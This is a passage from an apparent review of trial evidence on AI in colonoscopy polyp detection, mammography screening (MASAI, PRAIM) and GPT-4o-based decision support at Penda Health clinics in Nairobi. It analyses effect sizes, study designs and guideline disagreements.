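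In the trial by Wallace and colleagues, the miss rate halved while ADR hardly changed. This can happen because ADR counts each patient with an adenoma once, so an endoscopist who finds three adenomas in a patient instead of two misses fewer without raising ADR. Chance also contributed. In each group, 44 patients had no adenoma detected in the first pass. The second pass found adenomas in 3 of the 44 patients whose first pass used AI and in 13 of the 44 whose first pass did not.

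The tandem design also makes AI look somewhat better than it is, because the second pass uses AI only in the group whose first pass did not. Suppose each group has 100 adenomas, and a pass with AI finds 77% of those present while a pass without it finds 62%. With AI first, the endoscopist finds 77 adenomas, then 14 of the remaining 23, so the measured miss rate is 14 out of 91, or 15%. With AI second, the endoscopist finds 62, then 29 of the remaining 38, so the measured miss rate is 29 out of 91, or 32%. These are almost exactly the rates that Wallace and colleagues reported. But the first passes missed 23 and 38 adenomas, so in this example AI prevented about two-fifths of the misses, while the measured rates suggest it prevented about half.

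*The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, warns that learning and changes in behaviour can also affect the second examination. An endoscopist who has just examined the same bowel remembers where the polyps were, and one who expects AI to find more may search harder when it is on.

### Pooled results from 48 trials

Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients. They used a network meta-analysis, which compares several products through a shared comparator, in this case ordinary colonoscopy. From tandem trials they took only the first pass, which is a randomised comparison. Their main measure was the risk ratio, the adenoma detection rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

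The table shows the three products with the best-supported improvements. The last two columns apply each risk ratio to a clinic whose ADR is 35% without AI.

| Product | Trials | Risk ratio for ADR (95% interval) | Gain in percentage points | Colonoscopies per extra patient with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENDO-AID | 5 | 1.26 (1.14–1.40) | 9.1 | 11 |
| CADEYE | 12 | 1.18 (1.10–1.26) | 6.3 | 16 |
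| GI Genius | 11 | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) | 5.3 | 19 |

Shinozaki and colleagues rated their confidence in these three results as moderate. The ranking of the products is less certain, because the trials compared each one with ordinary colonoscopy and not with the other products. ENDO-AID may have done best because of the patients and endoscopists in its five trials.

Among all patients in the 48 trials, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 45.3% with AI and 38.6% without it, a difference of 6.7 points. ADR was higher with AI in 42 of the trials. *Tandem Study Design Is Less Likely to Demonstrate Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (Lee, Jeyalingam and colleagues, 2023) reported that tandem trials show a gain in ADR less often than parallel trials do. Yet the combined ADR in the seven tandem trials was 42.3% with AI and 36.2% without it, nearly the same difference as in the 41 parallel trials. Tandem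 trials probably fail to show a gain because most of them are small, since their designers wanted to measure miss rates.

The evidence on more dangerous lesions conflicts. An advanced adenoma measures at least 10 millimetres, has a finger-like (villous) structure, or contains highly abnormal cells. Sessile serrated lesions can also become cancerous. Endoscopists often miss them because they are flat, pale and covered in mucus, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Shinozaki and colleagues found that ENDO-AID and GI Genius may increase the detection of serrated lesions, with risk ratios of 1.36 and 1.25.

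*Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in the detection of advanced adenomas or serrated lesions for any product. It analysed 21 trials with 19,006 participants, excluding trials that combined AI with attachments or special imaging that can raise the adenoma detection rate by themselves. Only seven of the included trials reported serrated lesions.

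Fan and colleagues had too few trials to detect a modest gain. Their risk ratio for serrated lesions with ENDO-AID was 1.11, with an interval from 0.43 to 2.87, which includes the 1.36 that Shinozaki and colleagues found. For advanced adenomas with GI Genius, the interval ran from 0.77 to 1.50. The data are compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a substantial gain.

Combining trials of all the products gives a more precise estimate. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a statement by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), cites a review that combined 44 trials. Endoscopists found an advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion in 12.7% of patients when using AI and 11.5% without it, a risk ratio of 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32). AI therefore probably helps endoscopists find advanced lesions, but only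 in about one more patient per hundred.

### Two trials from 2026: Germany and Taiwan

Many of the earlier trials took place in academic hospitals. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, tested EndoMind, a system they had developed, in five German practices. The ten endoscopists each had more than ten years of experience. About 94% of the 914 patients had come for screening or a check-up after an earlier polyp removal.

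The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −4.5 to 7.7). Endoscopists found 261 adenomas with AI and 264 without it. Of the adenomas found with AI, 74% measured less than six millimetres, compared with 61% of those found without it. Endoscopists found 29 advanced adenomas with AI and 41 without it, though chance could explain that difference.

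The trial was too small to settle the question. Lux and colleagues designed it to detect a nine-point gain, because four earlier trials had reported gains of 8.8 to 15.2 points. They also had to exclude a sixth centre with 200 patients. They estimate that confirming an effect as small as theirs would take more than 6,000 patients per group, and a standard calculation with 80% power gives nearly 14,000. The confidence interval includes both no effect and the 6.7-point average of the 48 trials, so the result is only weak evidence against AI.

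*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at four Taiwanese hospitals whose endoscopists already had high adenoma detection rates (ADRs). Nearly two-thirds of the 1,356 patients analysed had tested positive on a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which looks for hidden blood in the stool. ADR was 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without it, a difference of 5.2 percentage points (−0.1 to 10.5).

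The trial mainly tested whether AI was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. That margin was ten points, so AI could have passed even if it had lowered ADR somewhat. AI passed easily, but just missed statistical significance on the stricter test of whether it was better. The estimated gain is close to the average of earlier trials, so calling this a negative result would be misleading.

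In an exploratory analysis, Hsu and colleagues found a significant gain in ADR with AI among FIT-positive patients, from 57.4% to 65.3%. Among all other patients, ADR was 45.7% with AI and 46.5% without it. The difference between the two effects is 8.6 points, with an interval of roughly −2 to 20, so it could be due to chance and doesn't establish that AI works only in high-risk patients.

Endoscopists found 0.21 more adenomas per colonoscopy with AI, and most of these (0.16) measured five millimetres or less. They found 0.26 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy with AI and 0.24 without it, and detection of serrated lesions did not improve. There was no sign that AI led endoscopists to remove many more harmless polyps.

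### Why results differ between trials

AI helps less when endoscopists already find an adenoma in most patients. The table groups the 48 trials in Shinozaki and colleagues' analysis by their ADR without AI, adding up the patients in each row.

| ADR without AI in the trial | Trials | Combined ADR without AI | Combined ADR with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 15 | 22.1% | 30.1% | 8.0 points |
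| 30% to 49% | 25 | 40.0% | 47.4% | 7.4 points |
| 50% or more | 8 | 61.2% | 62.7% | 1.5 points |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the pattern. If the group without AI by chance includes unusually many patients with adenomas, the trial moves towards the bottom row and its apparent gain shrinks. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because more than half of the patients in the bottom row come from one Spanish trial of 3,213 patients, in which ADR rose by only 2.4 points.

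A high adenoma detection rate (ADR) can reflect the patients as much as the endoscopist's skill. If 60% of a clinic's patients have adenomas, its ADR cannot exceed 60%. High-risk patients also often have several adenomas, so an endoscopist who misses one may still find another, which is enough for the patient to count towards the ADR. Lux and colleagues point out that fewer than 40% of the examinations in two earlier European trials were for screening, and that a survey of more than 200,000 Austrian screening colonoscopies found an ADR of about 22%.

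It is less clear whether inexperienced endoscopists gain more than experienced ones. In Taiwan, ADR rose by about ten percentage points among junior endoscopists and three among senior ones. The four German endoscopists with the lowest ADRs gained 5.9 points and the others 0.9, but these figures are very imprecise. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found a risk ratio for ADR of 1.17, about the same as in trials generally. They found no gain in detection of advanced adenomas (risk ratio 0.97, interval 0.73 to 1.29).

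One reason may be that AI cannot mark what the camera doesn't show. *Lower Adenoma Miss Rate of Computer-aided Detection-Assisted Colonoscopy* explains that endoscopists miss some adenomas that are on the screen and others that never appear on it. An endoscopist who pulls the tube out too quickly or doesn't look behind a fold can leave a polyp out of view. In one of the trials that Altal and colleagues pooled, trainees who had performed at most 20 colonoscopies had an ADR of 58% with AI and 61% without it. Beginners may need to learn to bring the whole lining into view before AI can help them much.

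Endoscopists know when AI is on, which may also affect the results. In the Taiwan trial, the pathologists didn't know which group a patient was in, but the endoscopists did. The endoscopists took an average of 9.1 minutes to withdraw the tube with AI, compared with 8.3 without it. Some of the extra time could have gone into examining what the AI had marked, but a longer search can also find more adenomas by itself. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists took longer and found more adenomas when they knew someone was timing them.

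Longer examinations don't explain the whole benefit, because Shinozaki and colleagues found similar gains in trials where withdrawal times did not differ significantly. The gains also held when they excluded trials whose authors had ties to the manufacturers. But neither analysis can rule out that endoscopists looked more carefully, or less carefully, without taking any longer.

### Why more adenomas may not mean fewer cancers

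ADR matters because patients of endoscopists with high ADRs are less likely to develop cancer after a colonoscopy. According to Hsu and colleagues, each additional percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, which appears between one colonoscopy and the next. If the same relationship held for the 6.7-point gain from AI, the risk would fall by about 18%.

That calculation assumes that AI raises ADR the way a better endoscopist does. Endoscopists with high ADRs may also be better at cleaning the bowel, looking behind folds and recognising large, flat growths. All these skills could reduce cancer among their patients. AI can raise ADR without changing any of these skills, by drawing a box around a three-millimetre bump. Many tiny adenomas will never become cancers in the patient's lifetime, and removing those brings no benefit.

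Finding more adenomas can also mean earlier repeat colonoscopies, because guidelines recommend them for people with more adenomas, even small ones. In Taiwan, 10.4% of patients examined with AI qualified for a repeat after three to five years under US guidelines, compared with 7.2% of those examined without it. The proportion who qualified for a repeat after three years was nearly the same in both groups.

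Some tiny adenomas do grow, however, and doctors can't tell in advance which ones will. The small increase in detection of advanced lesions could also prevent some cancers. The review that ESGE used included no trials that measured cancer or deaths, and a trial that did would have to be very large. Suppose that 82 in 10,000 people develop colorectal cancer within ten years of an ordinary colonoscopy and 71 in 10,000 after one with AI. A trial would need nearly 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

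### Why the guidelines disagree

Those cancer figures come from a computer simulation that informed three guidelines published in 2025. It also estimated that over ten years, AI would reduce deaths from colorectal cancer from 15 to 13 per 10,000 people and add about 635 surveillance colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The simulation took the relationship between ADR and cancer from observations of endoscopists, so the estimated benefit depends on the uncertain assumption that the extra adenomas found with AI matter as much as those endoscopists find without it.

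An international panel convened for the *BMJ* suggested against routine use of CADe (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). It considered the reduction in cancers highly uncertain and the effect on deaths small or absent, while more frequent colonoscopies would probably burden many patients. The recommendation was weak, meaning that a well-informed patient could reasonably choose otherwise.

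ESGE made a weak recommendation, by 13 votes to six, to use AI in colonoscopies for screening and for surveillance after earlier polyps. The majority thought that most people who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept the extra burden for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The minority thought the benefit was too small to justify finding more harmless polyps and scheduling more examinations.

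The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against CADe. Its *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) accepts that CADe raises ADR, but cites the added surveillance, the cost, and very low certainty about the effect on cancer and deaths. AGA says clinicians should not feel obliged to use the software but encourages them to start as it improves. In a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025), Shahnaz Sultan, one of the guideline's authors, said that AI was still finding the "easy-to-detect lesions" and would need to find the truly difficult ones before AGA could recommend it to everyone.

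The three panels disagreed mainly about values. The *BMJ* panel and the ESGE majority both tried to judge what well-informed patients would want, and reached opposite conclusions without good studies of patients' preferences. *Same evidence but different recommendations* suggests that membership also mattered. The *BMJ* panel included patients and methodologists, AGA's had clinicians and methodologists but no patients, and ESGE's had only clinicians. Three panels are too few to tell whether different members would have changed the recommendations.

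Another US body, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, has drafted guidance on CADe and invited comments until 5 July 2026 (ASGE, 2026). The draft covers advanced adenomas and cancers as well as ADR, which is sensible because the overall ADR gives little information about the lesions that matter most.

### Naming polyps during a live procedure

In the 2022 video study, endoscopists diagnosed polyps more accurately when they saw an AI's diagnosis. Live studies of optical diagnosis have been less encouraging. *Real-Time AI-Based Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps* (Barua and colleagues, 2022) compared endoscopists' visual diagnosis of small polyps with and without computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). Sensitivity for polyps that needed removal was 88.4% without AI and 90.4% with it. The share of diagnoses made with high confidence rose much more, from 74.2% to 92.6%.

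Doctors who are sure that a tiny polyp is harmless may be able to leave it in place, and doctors who are sure what a removed polyp is may not need to send it to a laboratory. The extra confidence would make about 18 more of every 100 polyps candidates for one of these options. But the benefit depends on whether the additional high-confidence diagnoses are correct often enough. An endoscopist who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will leave more adenomas behind or skip tests that would have revealed a mistake.

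Djinbachian and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, tested whether endoscopists add anything to the AI's diagnosis. They randomised 467 patients at one hospital in Montreal to have polyps of up to five millimetres diagnosed either by the AI alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the AI's diagnosis. Pathologists provided the reference diagnosis. In the AI-alone group, an endoscopist still had to find each polyp and point the camera at it.

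| | AI alone | Endoscopist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 238 | 229 |
| Polyps | 158 | 179 |
| Accuracy, all diagnoses | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy, high-confidence diagnoses | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Sensitivity for adenomas | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Specificity | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct follow-up interval | 91.5% | 82.1% |

These results show no synergy, because the endoscopists with AI did not outperform the AI alone. The published intervals imply that the true difference in accuracy could be anywhere from about 15 points in the AI's favour to five in the endoscopists' favour, so a small synergy is possible but a large one is unlikely. The trial had no group of unaided endoscopists, so it can't show whether the AI made them more accurate.

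It also doesn't show that the endoscopists made the AI's diagnoses worse, although Djinbachian and colleagues raise that possibility in comments quoted in MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*. The sensitivities, specificities and predictive values that MDedge reports imply that about 71% of the polyps in the AI-alone group were adenomas, compared with 61% in the endoscopists' group. Both the AI and the endoscopists were much better at recognising adenomas than other polyps, so the AI alone had an easier set. If the mix had been the same in both groups, those sensitivities and specificities would put their accuracy only about one point apart.

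The difference in follow-up intervals was statistically significant. In a comment on *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, the gastroenterologist Douglas Rex calls it an artefact of the diagnostic categories. The endoscopists could diagnose a sessile serrated lesion, which requires earlier follow-up, while the AI never gave that diagnosis. Endoscopists set an interval that was too short for 16.2% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the AI. Rex notes that neither people nor current software can reliably distinguish sessile serrated lesions from harmless hyperplastic polyps when they are tiny. Because the AI never diagnosed these lesions, it avoided false alarms but would also miss any real ones.

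An endoscopist can contribute even if they cannot tell when the AI is wrong. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, studied a rule under which optical diagnosis replaces the laboratory test only if the endoscopist and the AI agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the two agreed on 760 and were right on 91% of those, compared with 85% for the AI alone on all cases. The other 240 would go to the laboratory, so the endoscopist would not have to decide which diagnosis was right. But agreement is stronger evidence if the endoscopist diagnoses the polyp before seeing the AI's diagnosis, which the endoscopists in the Montreal trial did not do.

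## Studies with patients in mammography screening and primary care

The colonoscopy trials counted the adenomas that endoscopists found, which is only an indirect measure of benefit to patients. A large Swedish trial of breast screening counted both the cancers found at screening and those that appeared afterwards. In Kenya, researchers followed up patients whose clinicians had a language model checking their records during the visit. AI improved the immediate work in both settings, but how much patients benefited is less certain.

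### How AI divided the reading in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also marked suspicious areas on the images (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

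According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to one radiologist each rather than two. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% reduction in workload that the trial reported.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*. Interval cancers here are cancers diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

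| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found the extra cancers without raising the false positive rate, which was 1.5% both with and without AI in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. They called back 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not.

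### What the interval cancers show

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was noninferior on interval cancers, with a margin of 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher), so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference, 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial gives firmer evidence that radiologists did 44% less reading without a large increase in the cancers that screening missed.

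The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, and neither difference is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread because it came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 out of 6.76 without it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 1.2 more per 1,000 in the AI group.

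Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 has two possible explanations. AI may have found some cancers earlier than a later screening would have, which may make them easier to treat. Others might never have caused any harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis because it leads to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring because invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous. Results from the next screening round would help more, because if AI mainly found cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

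### A change in who reads what

MASAI tested a way of organising the work rather than how a radiologist responds to advice. AI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw marked on it. It may also have changed how carefully they looked, because cancers are much more common among high-risk examinations, as they are in the enriched sets that reader studies use. The trial can't separate these effects or show how often radiologists accepted correct marks and rejected wrong ones. It also couldn't test for synergy, because it had no AI-alone arm.

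Older mammography software, which spread through US clinics in the 2000s, marked suspicious spots, but radiologists still read every mammogram as before. Large comparisons in routine practice found no clear gain in accuracy. Most marks were false alarms, so radiologists had good reason to dismiss them. MASAI's better results could come from more accurate software, the new division of work, or both.

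Two other prospective studies help a little to tell these apart. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, so AI assistance did not change the number of readers. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, which suggests that modern software can help even when it is used only for advice. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer, which was close enough to count as noninferior. The review gives an average for these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it because the three were designed to answer different questions.

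### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger than MASAI but observational. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose between an AI viewer and their usual software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

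The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, an alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 diagnoses of cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some. The study did not follow the women long enough to show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, so we can't calculate the radiologists' uptake or resistance.

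Letting radiologists choose their software caused a serious problem for the comparison. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left the AI group with more easy examinations. Some teams of radiologists also used AI much more than others. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both problems by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the team and the AI's tag.

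| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and reverses the difference in recalls, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The researchers chose this model after learning how radiologists were using the software, and the paper's affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI, they found almost no effect, as expected if the adjustment works, but no such check can rule out every unmeasured difference between the groups.

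More than half of the adjusted gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. The gain in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what radiologists contribute when the AI tags an examination as normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this tag, and 20 of these women had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every six recalls among the other women in the group. In a simulation in which nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, adjusted detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. A screening programme would have to decide whether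 finding those 20 cancers justifies the extra reading and the false alarms.

Many Swedish regions have started using AI in breast screening, according to Lund University. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by a supervised internship, see most patients. While an officer fills in the electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, which checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment for mistakes. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read. A red alert appears as a pop-up that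 the officer must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still reject the advice.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had it, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table covers the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025. We calculated the error rates from two published figures, the reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

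| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18) |

This is augmentation in ordinary care, which the vignette trials could not show. However, the physicians rated records without seeing patients. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult were writing longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. If an officer asked the right question but didn't write down the answer, a physician reading the record would see an error. A prompt to complete the record would remove that apparent error without changing the patient's care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where this is most likely to happen. Some of the fall in diagnostic errors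 may have the same cause, because a diagnosis looks more convincing when the notes support it.

Two physicians rating the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. Such random disagreement tends to hide a real effect, so it doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

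### Getting clinicians to respond to alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version checked every visit automatically. Its designers first ran the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. They moved the check to when the officer finished an entry and left that part of the record.

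The designers also had to limit the number of red alerts. In early tests, the tool flagged so many missing details in patients' histories that officers could not realistically have dealt with them all. The designers relaxed the standard for histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. They added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

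These changes were not enough by themselves. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. Because the tool also ran invisibly for officers without access, Penda could compare the two groups. At first, the share was 35% to 40% in both, so the alerts made little difference to what officers did. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how their share compared with their peers'. The share fell to about 20% among officers with AI and stayed at about 40% among the others.

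Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap, and because Penda improved the software while it introduced the coaching, we can't tell how much each contributed. The officers with AI also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among the other officers. They may have learned from the alerts, or at least learned what to write in a record to avoid them.

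During the first weeks, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the officer had seen the alerts, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

### The randomised trial and its two answers

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers assigned all patients who saw the same clinical officer to the same group. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or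 emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds of failure were 8% higher with AI, but after adjustment for clinic and officer they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can point in opposite directions if the groups attended different clinics. The numbers below are invented to show how.

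| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 30 of 2,500 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

In this example, AI reduces failures at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because half of the patients in the AI group come from the clinic where failures are common, compared with a fifth of the patients in the group without AI. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

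The real trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The adjusted estimates also favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. A few officers with many patients and many failures could also have distorted the raw figures.

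The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is not strong evidence that AI worked. There were only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and two per officer, which provide little information about how clinics and officers differ. The estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more, which includes no effect.

### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

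Experts who reviewed 2,000 records from the trial rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes higher when officers had AI, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating on each. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the AI's own wording. More specific measures of care showed little change. Among feverish patients whose treatment the experts checked, 76% received antibiotics when the officer had AI and 79% when the officer did not, and there was no clear difference in how officers diagnosed or treated high blood pressure.

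One reason is that officers often did not fully follow the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of the alerts completely and 57% in part, and the experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28% of cases. This is under-reliance of the kind seen in the vignette trials. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so its results may be closer to what a clinic would get if it turned on the tool without making other changes.

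The control group may also have benefited from AI. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some control officers may already have learned from AI Consult. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned. Either effect would reduce the difference between the groups.

Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whether or not advice improves their treatment. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the records, but only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better (3.8% with AI and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance). If AI prevented a treatment error in seven of every 100 visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within 14 days, AI would improve the treatment of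 70 patients per 1,000 but prevent only 3.5 failures.

Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, and avoiding unnecessary antibiotics slows the spread of resistant bacteria, which mostly helps other people. Patients may not notice that their care was better. In the earlier study, 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had received the medicine they wanted. If so, refusing an unnecessary antibiotic could make a patient more likely to seek care again, which can count as a treatment failure.

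Modest benefits are hard to detect when outcomes are rare. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool whose advice officers could ignore. A trial would need about 20,000 patients per group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they estimated. Hospital admissions and deaths are more serious than treatment failure and less open to interpretation, but only 31 of the analysed patients were admitted or died. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

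## Routine use of polyp detection: results, clinicians' accounts and skills

In randomised trials, endoscopists usually find more adenomas when computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks polyps for them. Results in routine use have been less consistent. At Stanford, detection did not clearly improve, and the endoscopists disagreed about why. In Poland, after experienced endoscopists started using the software on some days, they found fewer adenomas on the days without it than they had before, which raised the concern that AI erodes doctors' skills.

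### The Stanford trial of GI Genius

For three months in 2022, Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit used GI Genius, the software from the 2022 video study, to mark polyps. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, compared 619 screening and surveillance colonoscopies from those months with 619 earlier ones by the same 24 endoscopists. They did not randomise patients but used five other Stanford units without the software as controls, in case detection had changed everywhere for some other reason. The endoscopists received standard training and did not know what the researchers expected to find. They turned the software on in 97% of eligible colonoscopies.

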